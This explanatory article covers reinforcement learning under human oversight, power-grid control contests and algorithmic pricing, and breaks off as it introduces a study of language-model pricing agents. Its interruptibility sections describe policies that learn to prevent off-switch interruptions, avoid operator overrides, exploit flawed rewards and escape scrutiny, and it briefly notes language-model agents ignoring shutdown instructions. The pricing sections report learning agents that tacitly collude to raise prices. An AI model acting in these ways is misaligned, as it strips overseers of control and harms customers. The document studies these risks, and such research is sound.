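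| Learning method | Allows for an override of the present action | Allows for later overrides | X or Y | North or south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximisation | Yes | Yes | Y | South |
| Q-learning | No | No | X | North |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No | X | North |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes | X | South |

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover programs that store a separate estimate for every state and action, not neural networks. They also require the system to execute every action in every state repeatedly. An operator who always overrides a particular action breaks that condition, because the system never learns that action's value. For empirical Sarsa, a stable solution may not exist.

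Langlois and Everitt then tested the methods in toy environments. They used evolution strategies, which search for whole policies with high total reward, to represent direct reward maximisation. In one environment, a supervisor could use an off switch to stop the program on its way to a goal. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to prevent the interruption.

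In another test, the program could collect a bottle of whisky, which gave a small reward but made many of its later actions random. The results were reversed here, with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drinking the whisky and the other two methods avoiding it. A method that ignores overrides ignores damage to itself for the same reason. A power-grid policy of this kind might keep relying on a circuit breaker that often fails to open.

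The third environment combined a flawed reward with imperfect oversight. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor consistently stopped them. The evolution strategy received the most reward and still exploited the flaw. Langlois and Everitt considered the low-scoring algorithms arguably preferable, because their behaviour made the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

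### Safe interruptibility

Five years earlier, Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* had studied the special case in which an operator temporarily takes over. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator then has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so the trip earns nothing. Trips outside therefore average 0.5, less than sorting earns, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner prefers the outdoor work.

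Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system *safely interruptible* if repeated interruptions don't stop it from learning to act as well as a system that expects no further interruptions. They proved that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa does not. They fixed Sarsa by updating it with an action drawn from its own policy, a variant Langlois and Everitt later called virtual Sarsa.

The proof requires the system to keep trying every action, so while it learns, an interruption cannot always take effect when the operator presses the button. Control room operators would find this hard to accept. In one version of the proof, an interruption takes effect with probability 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c reduces the failures but slows the learning. Engineers can avoid the problem by finishing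 the training before adding the override, but then the policy cannot adapt while in use.

Newspapers called safe interruptibility "Google's big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extended the idea to several learners, objected that installing a switch is easy but training a system not to avoid it is hard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), presented the idea as a new approach to *corrigibility*, the broader problem of building systems that accept correction.

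Orseau and Armstrong left scheduled interruptions as an open problem. If an operator shuts a system down every night at 2am, the system should not resist, but it should finish or pause its work beforehand. Planned maintenance on a power grid is the same kind of event. A policy that ignored the schedule completely would keep sending power towards a line about to close.

### Learning what operators accept, or escaping their judgement

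Suppose the operator replaces X because it overloads an old cable, which the reward does not account for. A policy that switches to Y has learned something useful that its designers left out. Q-learning would propose X every evening, and the operator would have to catch it each time.

Roboticists already train robots on human overrides deliberately. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method that treats the start of a human takeover as a negative reward. The person's correction does not need to be nearly optimal, because the decision to step in is itself informative. Another method, Sirius, uses takeovers as examples of what to do and as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot.

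But a policy that maximises reward responds to how often the operator steps in, whatever the reason. In the example, X becomes the better choice again once the override rate drops below 3/8. The rate may drop because engineers have replaced the cable, or because the operator has stopped looking closely. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways to avoid overrides: steering towards situations where overrides are less likely, and choosing actions in the current situation that do not trigger them. Neither requires the operator to approve of the result. Langlois and Everitt also cite an earlier experiment in which a program learned to defeat an automatic filter on its actions.

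Operators make mistakes too. If they reject X only because it is unfamiliar, a policy that settles on Y gives up 3 every evening, and nobody finds out because the policy no longer proposes X. Operators' decisions may also depend on more than the present state. For example, an operator might accept an action after a good hour but reject it after a bad one. *Q-OIL* (2026), which draws on records of real interventions, models when a person steps in separately from what they then do, and lets both depend on recent history.

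Learning from overrides is most defensible when operators have enough information to judge the system's decisions. They could also review a random sample of the decisions they did not override. If overrides become rarer but the sampled decisions are no better, the policy is probably not learning what operators want.

### When an override looks like an attack

Adversarial training adds another difficulty, because an override can have the same mathematical form as an attack. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, trained simulated robots on the assumption that, with probability α, an adversary replaces the chosen action with the worst possible one. The executed action then follows the mixture

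(1 − α)π + απ̄

where π̄ is the adversary's policy. If π̄ is the operator's policy instead, the same formula describes an override. The method has real attractions, since the robots often performed better even when nothing disturbed them. But a policy trained this way prepares for an operator who does as much harm as possible.

Suppose a grid can be in arrangement A, worth 10 if the policy keeps control and 0 if an adversary takes over, or in arrangement B, worth 8 and 6 in the same two cases. If the chance of a takeover is α = 0.3, A averages 7 and B averages 7.4, so the policy picks B. Now suppose the person who takes over is a competent operator trying to help, who would get 9 from A and 8 from B. A then averages 9.7 and B averages 8, but the policy still plans for an adversary, so it picks B and loses 1.7 on average.

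Newer work often assumes a weaker adversary. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the adversary can change each action only by a limited amount. Such an adversary resembles a badly calibrated valve more than an operator who takes over completely.

Grid2Op, a power-grid simulator from the French grid operator RTE, announces maintenance in advance, while accidental failures and attacks come without warning. All three then appear in the same countdown to when the policy may reconnect the line. A policy can recognise planned work from the forecast. But if an operator opens a line by hand because of a nearby fire, the policy may receive much the same data as it would in an attack. Training can make attacks and operator actions even harder to tell apart. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*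 (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) presents an opponent, designed for a grid competition, that cuts only lines that also undergo maintenance.

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports that most entries in RTE's competitions since 2020 have a fixed rule that reconnects a disconnected line as soon as possible. Some also return the grid to its standard layout once the lines are lightly loaded. These rules make sense in the simulator, which blocks reconnection during maintenance, so the policy never has to learn when not to reconnect a line. In a control room, the same rules could undo an operator's correction unless engineers add a lock or tell the policy who disconnected the line. This is a prediction based on how engineers build and train these systems, not a report of an accident.

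### Handing control back

An override can cause trouble even if the policy has not learned to avoid or resist it. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone crossing an area with ten other aircraft. The policy had a memory because its sensors gave it incomplete information. During an override, that memory kept updating from a flight path the policy had not chosen.

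Each flight with an override was paired with one that started from the same conditions and had no override. In one set of tests, a single two-second override turned success into failure in about 48% of the pairs. Four half-second overrides did so in about 30%, although the total time was the same. Copying only the memory from an interrupted flight into its uninterrupted twin separated the effect of memory from that of position, and it raised the collision rate by 4.6%. Clearing the memory when the policy regained control made collisions more common, because it also discarded useful information.

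Conrad and colleagues got much better results when they gave the policy two more inputs, the action it had proposed and a signal that a supervisor had replaced that action. They tried three network designs that used these inputs. The rate of collisions that occurred only in the interrupted flight fell from 15% to between 4% and 6%. The standard policy had also trained with overrides, so practice alone does not explain the gain. When a human operator took over, the share of flights lost to the override fell from about 65% to between 21% and 25%. That test used one operator and 40 flights per design, all in a simplified two-dimensional simulator.

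During training, Conrad and colleagues did not credit or blame the policy's proposed action for what happened while the supervisor was steering, but their estimates of long-run reward still included those periods. A policy trained this way could therefore learn to avoid later overrides, much as empirical Sarsa does. The policy could do nothing to make overrides rarer in these experiments because they came at random times during training, but operators on a real grid step in because of what the policy does.

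### The Air Force drone and evidence from real systems

A well-known story of an AI system turning on its supervisor describes a test that never took place. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in Britain about a simulated drone that "killed" its operator for interfering with its mission. The War Zone helped spread the story in *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test*, and later added a correction.

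Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that on 2 June the Society published a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton said. The story illustrates behaviour that direct reward maximisation could favour in theory, but it is not evidence about any trained system, even a simulated one.

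Robots have been trained with human takeovers, so overrides can be useful for teaching, but this work does not measure how often a deployed policy learns to escape supervision. In recent tests, some language-model agents did not always obey shutdown instructions. For a grid or a delivery fleet, the most direct evidence would come from the operator's own logs, provided they record both the action the policy chose and the action the system executed.

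## Power grid experiments, from simulator to control room

In 2019 RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of public contests in which programs try to keep a simulated grid working. Contestants used algorithms that had succeeded in games, including AlphaZero's, and in 2020 RTE added an opponent to the training set-up. Nobody transferred a policy trained in a game to a grid. The tools that have since reached control rooms mostly use other methods.

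### The simulated grid

A power line that carries too much current overheats and sags towards the ground. Electricity spreads over the network according to physics, so operators can't choose which line it takes. When one line fails, its current shifts to the others and may overload them in turn.

Operators relieve an overloaded line in two main ways. *Redispatch* changes how much each power station produces, and is expensive because producers want compensation. A *topology action* reroutes power by switching lines or changing connections inside a substation, and costs almost nothing. In Grid2Op, the simulator used in most of the contests, each substation has two busbars, which are conductors that join everything connected to them. Putting some lines on one busbar and the rest on the other splits the substation in two and changes the power flows around it.

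The number of ways to split a substation grows quickly with the number of connections. Seven connections can each go to either busbar, which gives 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. Half of these are mirror images of the other half, and one of the remaining 64 leaves the substation whole, so there are 63 ways to split it. With 17 connections there are 65,535. Conventional optimisation is difficult with this many options, which helps explain why grid operators became interested in reinforcement learning.

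A contest program makes a decision every five simulated minutes, or about 8,000 times a month. By default it can change only one substation and one line at each step. If a line stays overloaded for several steps, the simulator disconnects it. Real operators must also keep voltages within a safe range and balance generation against demand, but the simulator handles both for the contestants, according to van der Sar and colleagues.

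An episode ends early if demand goes unmet, if the grid breaks into separate pieces, or if any customer or generator loses its connection, so the simulator treats the loss of one town and the loss of the whole country as the same failure. A real operator on the edge of a collapse can resort to *load shedding*, deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Contestants' programs can split substations, switch lines, adjust generators and use batteries, but they cannot shed load. A policy trained this way therefore cannot learn whom to cut off or when, and policies that do learn load shedding come from other simulators.

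Real grids also follow the *N-1 rule*, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single component. Suppose two lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, together bring 150 megawatts to a city. Each carries 75, which is within its limit, but if one fails, the other has to carry 150. This grid breaks the N-1 rule even while both lines are working. The early contests did not test for such weaknesses beyond planned maintenance, so a program could do well without preparing for a failure.

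### RTE's opponent

RTE introduced its opponent to make programs prepare for losing a line. As Omnes and colleagues describe it, the opponent cuts one line for four hours in every 24, starting at a random time. It picks the line at random from a set of ten, with more weight on lines that are carrying more than usual. A line at 90% of its limit that averages 60% gets a weight of 1.5, while a line that always runs at 90% gets a weight of 1.

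This opponent does not learn or target a particular program's weaknesses. The RTE team considered training an opponent instead, but that would have required a varied set of reliable programs to train it against. Minimax safety guarantees apply only to a policy that has prepared for the worst opponent, and a random opponent is much weaker than that.

Omnes and colleagues ran leading programs from two of the 2020 contests with and without the opponent. Doing nothing scores 0, surviving every scenario scores 80, and saving energy can raise the score to 100.

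| Program | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Leading entry from the contest without an opponent | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Best entry from the contest with the opponent | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Second entry from that contest | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| Third entry from that contest | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| Simple program that only reconnects lines | 25.8 | 10.8 |

The program trained without the opponent lost two-thirds of its score, while the best program trained with it lost about a seventh. Omnes and colleagues caution that they could not draw a firm conclusion because they had only one strong program from the earlier contest. The programs also differed in design, and the third entry lost a good deal despite training with the opponent.

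The researchers then switched off the opponent and tested the programs more directly against the N-1 rule. At every step of 24 week-long scenarios, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked whether another line would overload. The program that had scored best under attack was also the best prepared. The other two entries from its contest did about as well as the simple reconnecting program, despite much higher scores. Omnes and colleagues think these programs rely on repairing the grid after a line fails. That can earn a good score, but the N-1 rule requires the grid to be ready beforehand.

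### An adversary that learns

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained an opponent by rewarding it for lowering the grid program's reward. The opponent could cut a line every 50 steps, or about once every four hours. It could choose from about a sixth of the lines, excluding those whose loss would cause an immediate blackout. The programs it attacked included the winners of two 2020 contests, and the tests used a grid with 36 substations. The table gives the average time before a blackout in scenarios lasting up to 72 hours.

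| Program | No cuts | Random cuts | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the contest without an opponent | 61.5 hours | 4.6 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Winner of the contest with RTE's opponent | 72 hours | 8.7 hours | 0.6 hours |

The learned adversary reduced the winners' performance by more than 90%. Random line cuts alone reduced it by more than 70%, so much of the weakness did not depend on a learned attacker. Few real grids lose an important line every four hours, so these survival times are weak evidence of how long either program would last in ordinary weather.

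Results without attacks were a poor guide to results with them. In a separate test, the winner of the contest without an opponent scored 47.9 when there were no attacks, and the third-placed program scored 2.7. Against the same learned adversary, the winner scored −81.7 and the third-placed program −64.9, so an operator who chose between them on the first result would have picked the one that did worse under attack.

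Pan and colleagues next used adversarial training to strengthen the winning agent from the contest that had no opponent. They trained it normally for 100 rounds, then for another 100 against a fixed adversary. On the scale below, 0 is the score for doing nothing on a grid without attacks.

| Adversary during training | Score with no cuts | Score with random cuts | Score with learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
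| None | 41.2 | −72.1 | −76.5 |
| Random cuts | 42.2 | −60.2 | −85.7 |
| Random cuts favouring heavily loaded lines | 44.9 | −69.3 | −82.8 |
| Learned adversary | 56.3 | −24.1 | −39.0 |

Training against the learned adversary helped in every test. The program did better even when nobody attacked, surviving all ten scenarios without a blackout, so preparing for an attacker had no visible drawback here, unlike in the earlier reserve example. Programs that practised against random cuts improved much less, so the extra training time does not explain the gain.

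The third row uses RTE's approach of favouring heavily loaded lines. It gave little protection against the learned adversary, which suggests that the contest's opponent was too weak to prepare a program for a deliberate attack. Even the best program scored below 0 under attack. Pan and colleagues tested that program against the learned adversary it had trained with, and left repeated rounds of attack and defence to future work. In Go, new attackers overcame defences that had worked well against old ones.

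### AlphaZero without an opponent

AlphaZero plays Go by searching ahead, trying its own moves and the opponent's replies. On a power grid, each branch of the search is a series of switching actions, and the simulator calculates the effect of each. The search starts when a line gets close to its limit. A neural network then learns to choose the action that kept the grid running longest. The algorithm comes from games, but the neural network, reward and simulator are new.

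Van der Sar and colleagues report that a team using this approach came third in 2021 and won in 2022. For its winning entry, the team cut the list of switching actions to 2,000 and added a separate controller for redispatch. The programs in second and third place in 2022 did not use learning. One searched a list of 314 topology actions by brute force, and its developers had tried reinforcement learning without getting better results. The other compared 1,000 randomly selected line-switching actions, combined with redispatch, and picked the one that most reduced the highest line load.

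Most of the learned programs also rely on the simulator while they run. They shortlist several actions, simulate each one and carry out the best. Van der Sar and colleagues identify only one contest program, a joint winner in 2019, that acted without this check.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) examined which parts of the AlphaZero approach matter, using the 14-substation grid of the first contest and four-week scenarios of 8,064 steps. The best version survived 98.43% of the steps on average, compared with 92.83% for an older version of the same method, 91.80% for the best rival learning method and 10.5% for doing nothing. AlphaZero needed about 40 million training steps, while the rival method needed about 100,000.

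The improvement from 92.83% to 98.43% came from a simpler reward:

r = 1 if the grid is still working, and 0 if it has failed or the action was illegal

The older reward also penalised heavily loaded and disconnected lines. Agents rewarded for reducing energy losses reached 6,705 steps, though those runs hit a time limit before training finished. Agents whose reward combined four aims, including low cost and staying close to the standard layout, reached only 4,484. Zetto and colleagues think the more complex rewards misdirected the search. An action that briefly raises the load on a line may keep the grid running an hour later, and a reward that penalises the higher load can steer the search away from that action.

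The yes-or-no reward works well because the researchers also measure success by survival. The reward is the same for a month with every line at 99% of its limit as for a month at 60%, although the first leaves no margin for a failure. A grid company that adopted this reward would have to limit costs and wear and enforce the N-1 rule separately.

An average survival of 98.43% could still mean that about one month in 32 ends in a blackout, if failing scenarios collapse halfway through on average. The reported figure for each version is its peak during training, averaged over four runs, and the grid is far smaller than a real one.

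Zetto and colleagues conclude that "pure reinforcement learning is not sufficient". Their baseline includes hand-written rules, also used in other contest programs, that reconnect lines and restore the standard layout. Another rule keeps the program idle until a line reaches 98% of its limit. Search also worked well without guidance from a trained network, reaching 7,220 steps with less training than the guided versions. Much of the program's performance may therefore come from the search and the rules. Search depends on an accurate simulator, so using this method on a live grid would require a model that closely matched the equipment.

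### Larger grids and several policies

Results on 14 substations do not carry over easily to larger grids. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard set of tests, built with RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz, in which a score of 1 means surviving a whole month. With topology actions and a rule to do nothing while the lines are safe, the best standard algorithm scored 0.99 on 14 substations. The best result in the same tests was 0.29 on 36 substations and 0.28 on 118.

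These tests show how much the hand-written rules contribute. On the small grid, the rule to do nothing while the lines are safe raised one algorithm's score from 0.07 to 0.86. The scores do not show the limits of what learning can do, because the team used general-purpose algorithms, gave them 48 hours of computing and did not tune them the way contestants tune their entries.

The team also added safety requirements to the training objective. One version penalised any unmet demand or separation of the grid, and another penalised overloaded lines. With these penalties, the algorithm controlled even the small grid badly and still often broke the limits.

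Real networks usually have several control centres, each with a partial view. In *MARL2GRID-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) divided the grids into zones and gave each its own policy. On 14 substations, the best group of policies survived 79% of the time in two years of test data, while a single policy that saw the whole grid survived 38%. On 118 substations, the same method failed at topology control. Actions that relieved one zone often overloaded lines far away, and early mistakes could leave the grid in a state it never recovered from.

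Redispatch was easier. On the 118-substation grid, separate policies survived 58% of the time and a single policy 67%, compared with 29% for doing nothing. All the policies in these tests shared one reward, so any improvement for the whole grid raised the reward for each of them. Neighbouring grid companies may bear different costs, in which case the problems of general-sum games return.

The rule of doing nothing while the lines were safe had improved single policies in the earlier tests, but with several policies it lowered average survival on the small grid to about 20%. The researchers think the rule left the policies too few chances to practise acting together.

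Both teams list ways their tests differ from real grids. Large networks have hundreds or thousands of connection points, and the demand and generation data in the tests are synthetic. The tests cut lines at random as a substitute for the N-1 rule, which operators apply to each possible single failure. The simulator also disconnects a line after a short overload, whereas real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. It leaves out very fast electrical disturbances and much of the behaviour of protective equipment. The 2026 team proposes running any learned policy first in simulation, then in shadow mode, where it receives live data but its choices are not carried out, and with safety filters, before wider use.

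### GridOptions in TenneT's control room

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes one of the first AI-based tools to reach a grid control room, at the Dutch grid operator TenneT. The tool offers choices to control room operators and does not use reinforcement learning. The software company Artelys, which helped build it, had taken second place in the 2023 contest with a learned program, so experience from the contests may have reached the control room even though the policies did not.

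GridOptions plans the next day's switching for nine substations, in an area where new solar parks have put pressure on the grid. Starting from forecasts of supply and demand, it works in stages:

1. It uses a fast approximation to calculate the power flows for every arrangement within set limits, both in normal operation and after single failures.
2. It keeps arrangements that stay safe for long stretches of the day.
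3. It links them into day-long plans and gives each change a cost, based on line loads, the amount of switching and the complexity of the layout. It then finds the cheapest plans under many different weightings of these aims.
4. It groups similar plans, keeps 20 to 30 varied ones and checks them with the more accurate software that operators already use.

An operator then compares the plans and picks one. With a learned policy, somebody has to set the balance between safety, effort and simplicity before training starts. With GridOptions, the operator decides that balance after seeing what each plan would involve, and can also consider facts that were not available when the software ran.

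Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. TenneT scaled back the design for the first version in service, using a fixed shortlist of plans because calculating new ones every day took too long and operators would have had to understand an unfamiliar set each evening. It proposed to update the shortlist about once a month, after discussing new plans with the operators. A learned policy that produced a new arrangement every five minutes would put much more strain on the people checking it.

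Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it, and reported the results in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025). AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project, supported the study. All eight operators completed a series of set tasks, some with help. They rated their trust in AI tools at 69 out of 100. Three also rated the tool's usability, at 92 on average, and reported almost no workload. The researchers had chosen two of those three for doing especially well on the tasks, so these ratings may be too favorable.

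The test shows that operators can use GridOptions comfortably, but it did not include a case in which the tool gave poor advice, so it does not show that they would catch its mistakes. The operators also did not have to override anything, because the tool cannot act on its own.

### Why operators refuse a switch

Operators may all reject an arrangement that works in a simulator. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, a paper for the international power-engineering association CIGRE, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed arrangements to European operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into a list of constraints. A proposal should relieve one line without overloading another, satisfy the N-1 rule, keep voltages safe and use few switching actions. Operators also need to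 coordinate with neighbouring grids.

Grid2Op omits or simplifies several of these constraints. It controls voltage for the program, and Zetto and colleagues' survival reward does not penalize switching. A policy could do very well in training and still propose changes every day that operators would reject. If operators regularly overrode the policy, it might learn nothing from the overrides, or it might learn which proposals they accept, depending on its algorithm. Adding the constraints before training would avoid some of this conflict. GridOptions already accounts for several, including the N-1 rule and the amount of switching.

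Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), the successor to National Grid ESO, reports in *Network Topology Optimisation* that 13 grid operators use partly developed tools of this kind, mostly to plan hours or days ahead. It found no grid company that had fully built such a tool into its other systems. Only a handful of operators had begun to use machine learning for this purpose.

Balancing the British grid cost about £2.5 billion in 2023/24. NESO estimates that using two or three switching actions together, instead of the usual one, could save an extra 1 to 3% of such costs, possibly £75 million a year. A tool in North America has already saved $100 million in congestion costs. University studies suggest that savings could reach half of congestion costs, but those plans take a long time to compute and require more simultaneous switching than a control room could manage.

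According to NESO, a trained neural network gives answers very quickly and can find strategies that people have missed, but it is hard to interpret, performs poorly when the grid changes and becomes less accurate on unfamiliar data. Poor performance after grid changes is a serious weakness because maintenance and new connections keep altering the grid. This weakness also fits Gary Marcus's warning that game-playing methods need stable settings.

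NESO found that operators did not object to AI if it helped with their work. The obstacles were often practical. Many tools use a different grid model from the control room's, and keeping the two consistent takes a lot of effort. A learned policy would have the same problem, because the network it acts on might no longer match the one it trained on.

### Exact planning as a competitor

Researchers often justify learned policies by arguing that a grid has too many possible arrangements to search exactly. That argument has become weaker for day-ahead planning. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) found all the best plans for a congested day on part of TenneT's grid in under three minutes, not counting the time spent calculating the power flows for each arrangement.

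Choosing freely among at least 19,590 arrangements for each of 24 hours gives more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans. But operators want few changes, so the researchers divided the day into blocks of hours with the same arrangement. A plan with five changes has six blocks, and the changes can fall at any five of the 23 boundaries between hours. That leaves

23! / (5! × 18!) = 33,649

ways to divide the day. For each block, the program looks for the arrangement that keeps the worst line load lowest after any single failure. It repeats this for different numbers of changes and levels of complexity, and for different choices of when to use the standard layout. It then discards any plan that another plan matches or beats on every aim.

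With the standard layout, a single failure could have pushed a line to 144% of its limit. The exact method found plans that kept every line below 100%, including one with a single change during the day. A plan with five changes brought the highest load down to about 80%. The researchers also tried an evolutionary search, which improves a pool of plans by combining and altering them. In 30-minute runs, it never found a plan that kept every line below 100%. The most successful version found only 9 of the 83 best combinations of safety, switching and simplicity.

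The study did not test a reinforcement learning policy, so it does not show that exact planning performs better than one. It covers one day, assumes the forecast is correct and uses the fast approximation of power flow, which ignores voltage problems. Calculating the flows beforehand also takes a lot of computing time. A policy that reacts within seconds could still be useful when a line fails unexpectedly.

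Groeneveld and colleagues suggest training a neural network to imitate the exact method's plans, so that it could produce similar plans in near real time. It would learn from solved examples, without an opponent or trial and error. Engineers could also compare its plans with the exact answers for days they had already solved, which was not done for most contest programs.

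## Pricing and trading agents, in simulated markets and in field data

Unlike a grid policy, which mostly deals with weather and breakdowns, a pricing policy has rivals that respond to what it does. These rivals differ from opponents in Go because sellers can all gain at once if customers pay more. Economists call it *collusion* when sellers coordinate to keep prices high, and *tacit collusion* when they do so without communicating.

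In most experiments on this problem, researchers used a learning algorithm also used in games to train new policies in a simulated market, rather than moving a trained game policy into a market. Since 2024, some have instead had general-purpose language models set prices.

### How two sellers can gain together

Many of these experiments use the same simple market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and each sets its price without knowing the other's. With prices p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

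q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The final 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing.

| Prices | Seller 1 earns | Seller 2 earns | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 94 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 73 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.65, seller 2 charges 1.92 | 41.2 | 19.5 | 84 |

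The first row shows the competitive outcome, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The second shows what a monopolist that owned both firms would choose. In the second row, the sellers earn one and a half times as much as in the first, while customers pay more and buy less.

In the third row, seller 1 gains 7.4 by cutting its price, which makes high prices hard to sustain. But if the cut leads both sellers to charge 1.47 in the next round, seller 1 loses 11.5 in that round. A seller that values next-round profit at 95% of present profit counts that loss as 10.9, so the cut is unprofitable. The threat of a short price war can therefore keep prices high in a repeated market.

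### Q-learning sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether two Q-learning programs would discover this by themselves. The programs knew nothing about demand and could not communicate. Each round went as follows:

1. Each seller chose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.
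2. Each earned its profit and saw both prices. The latest pair of prices was the state, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 states.
3. Each updated one of its 225 × 15 = 3,375 Q-learning estimates, one for each price in each state.
4. With a probability that shrank over time, each chose its next price at random. In the main experiment this probability was still about 14% after 500,000 rounds.

A session ended once neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured the result by the *profit gain*

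Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, Δ ranged from 70% to 90%. The main experiment gave 85%, or profits of about 32 in the table's units.

More competitors reduced the gain but did not eliminate it. Δ was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Δ fell below 60% when a seller entered and left the market at random. It fell to 16% when the programs gave little weight to future profits, as the theory of price wars predicts.

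Calvano and colleagues then stopped the learning and forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the other responded by cutting its price to about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. They concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

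### Punishment, or a habit of the pair

A drop and recovery in prices may look like retaliation when it has another cause. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and reproduced both the high prices and the response to a price cut. They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the other seller responded with the same kind of drop, although the increase had not harmed it.

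The way the two policies interact may explain this. In 914 pairs, all 225 states eventually led back to the same prices, so the sellers would have returned to those prices after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found much the same in 92% of their sessions, but they interpreted it as cooperation resuming after punishment. They also pointed out that after a small cut both sellers cut further, which would not happen if prices were simply returning to their usual level. The reaction to price rises weakens that argument, though the sellers could in principle be punishing any departure from the usual prices.

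Stronger evidence comes from calculating the most profitable response to each trained seller. The forced one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original study, but a longer plan that accounted for the rival's reactions raised profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained under conditions closer to the original, the possible gain was still 10.4%. The threat therefore did not protect the high prices from a capable competitor. Those prices lasted because the programs had stopped experimenting before they found a better plan.

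This distinction matters little to customers, who pay the higher price either way, but it matters to regulators. As *Learning to Charge More* (2025) points out, a test for punishment would miss high prices that do not depend on it. The distinction also matters to the firm. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes such programs as easy to fool and risky to run without close supervision.

### Training time and unfamiliar rivals

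With a moderate level of exploration, sessions took about 850,000 rounds to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports that German petrol stations change prices about once an hour. At that pace, a million rounds would take more than a century.

Q-learning is slow because it updates one estimate at a time without learning anything about neighbouring prices. Frick replaced it with the newer soft actor-critic algorithm, whose neural networks generalise from one price to similar ones. Agents using this algorithm could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly price changes. In 36% of simulations, the learned punishments made a one-round price change unprofitable. In the rest, such a change typically gained only hundredths of a percent. Six years is still a long time to experiment on real customers, and the simulated market had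 steady demand and no new competitors.

Calvano and colleagues explain why training a policy in a simulator first, as DeepMind did with its Go programs, works less well for pricing. Most of what a program learns about a zero-sum board game remains useful against a new opponent, but sellers can collude only if both have learned matching habits. When they paired sellers from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The new pairs kept learning and recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

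Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated this test without further learning. Their price index, on which 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The two independently trained Diplomacy programs failed in a similar way when paired. Customers benefit from the lower prices, but only until the policies retrain against each other in the live market.

The sellers in these experiments also ran the same algorithm, which may make coordination easier. Calvano and colleagues varied the sellers' costs and still found a Δ of 71% when one seller's cost was four times the other's, but they left sellers with different types of algorithm to later work. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning. However, a firm doesn't need Q-learning to punish price cuts. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*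 (2025) uses an algorithm that punishes a price cut for one round and then cooperates again, and a programmer could write that rule by hand.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need the long training period because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two copies of GPT-4 in the same market for 300 rounds. Each copy saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the rival being a computer.

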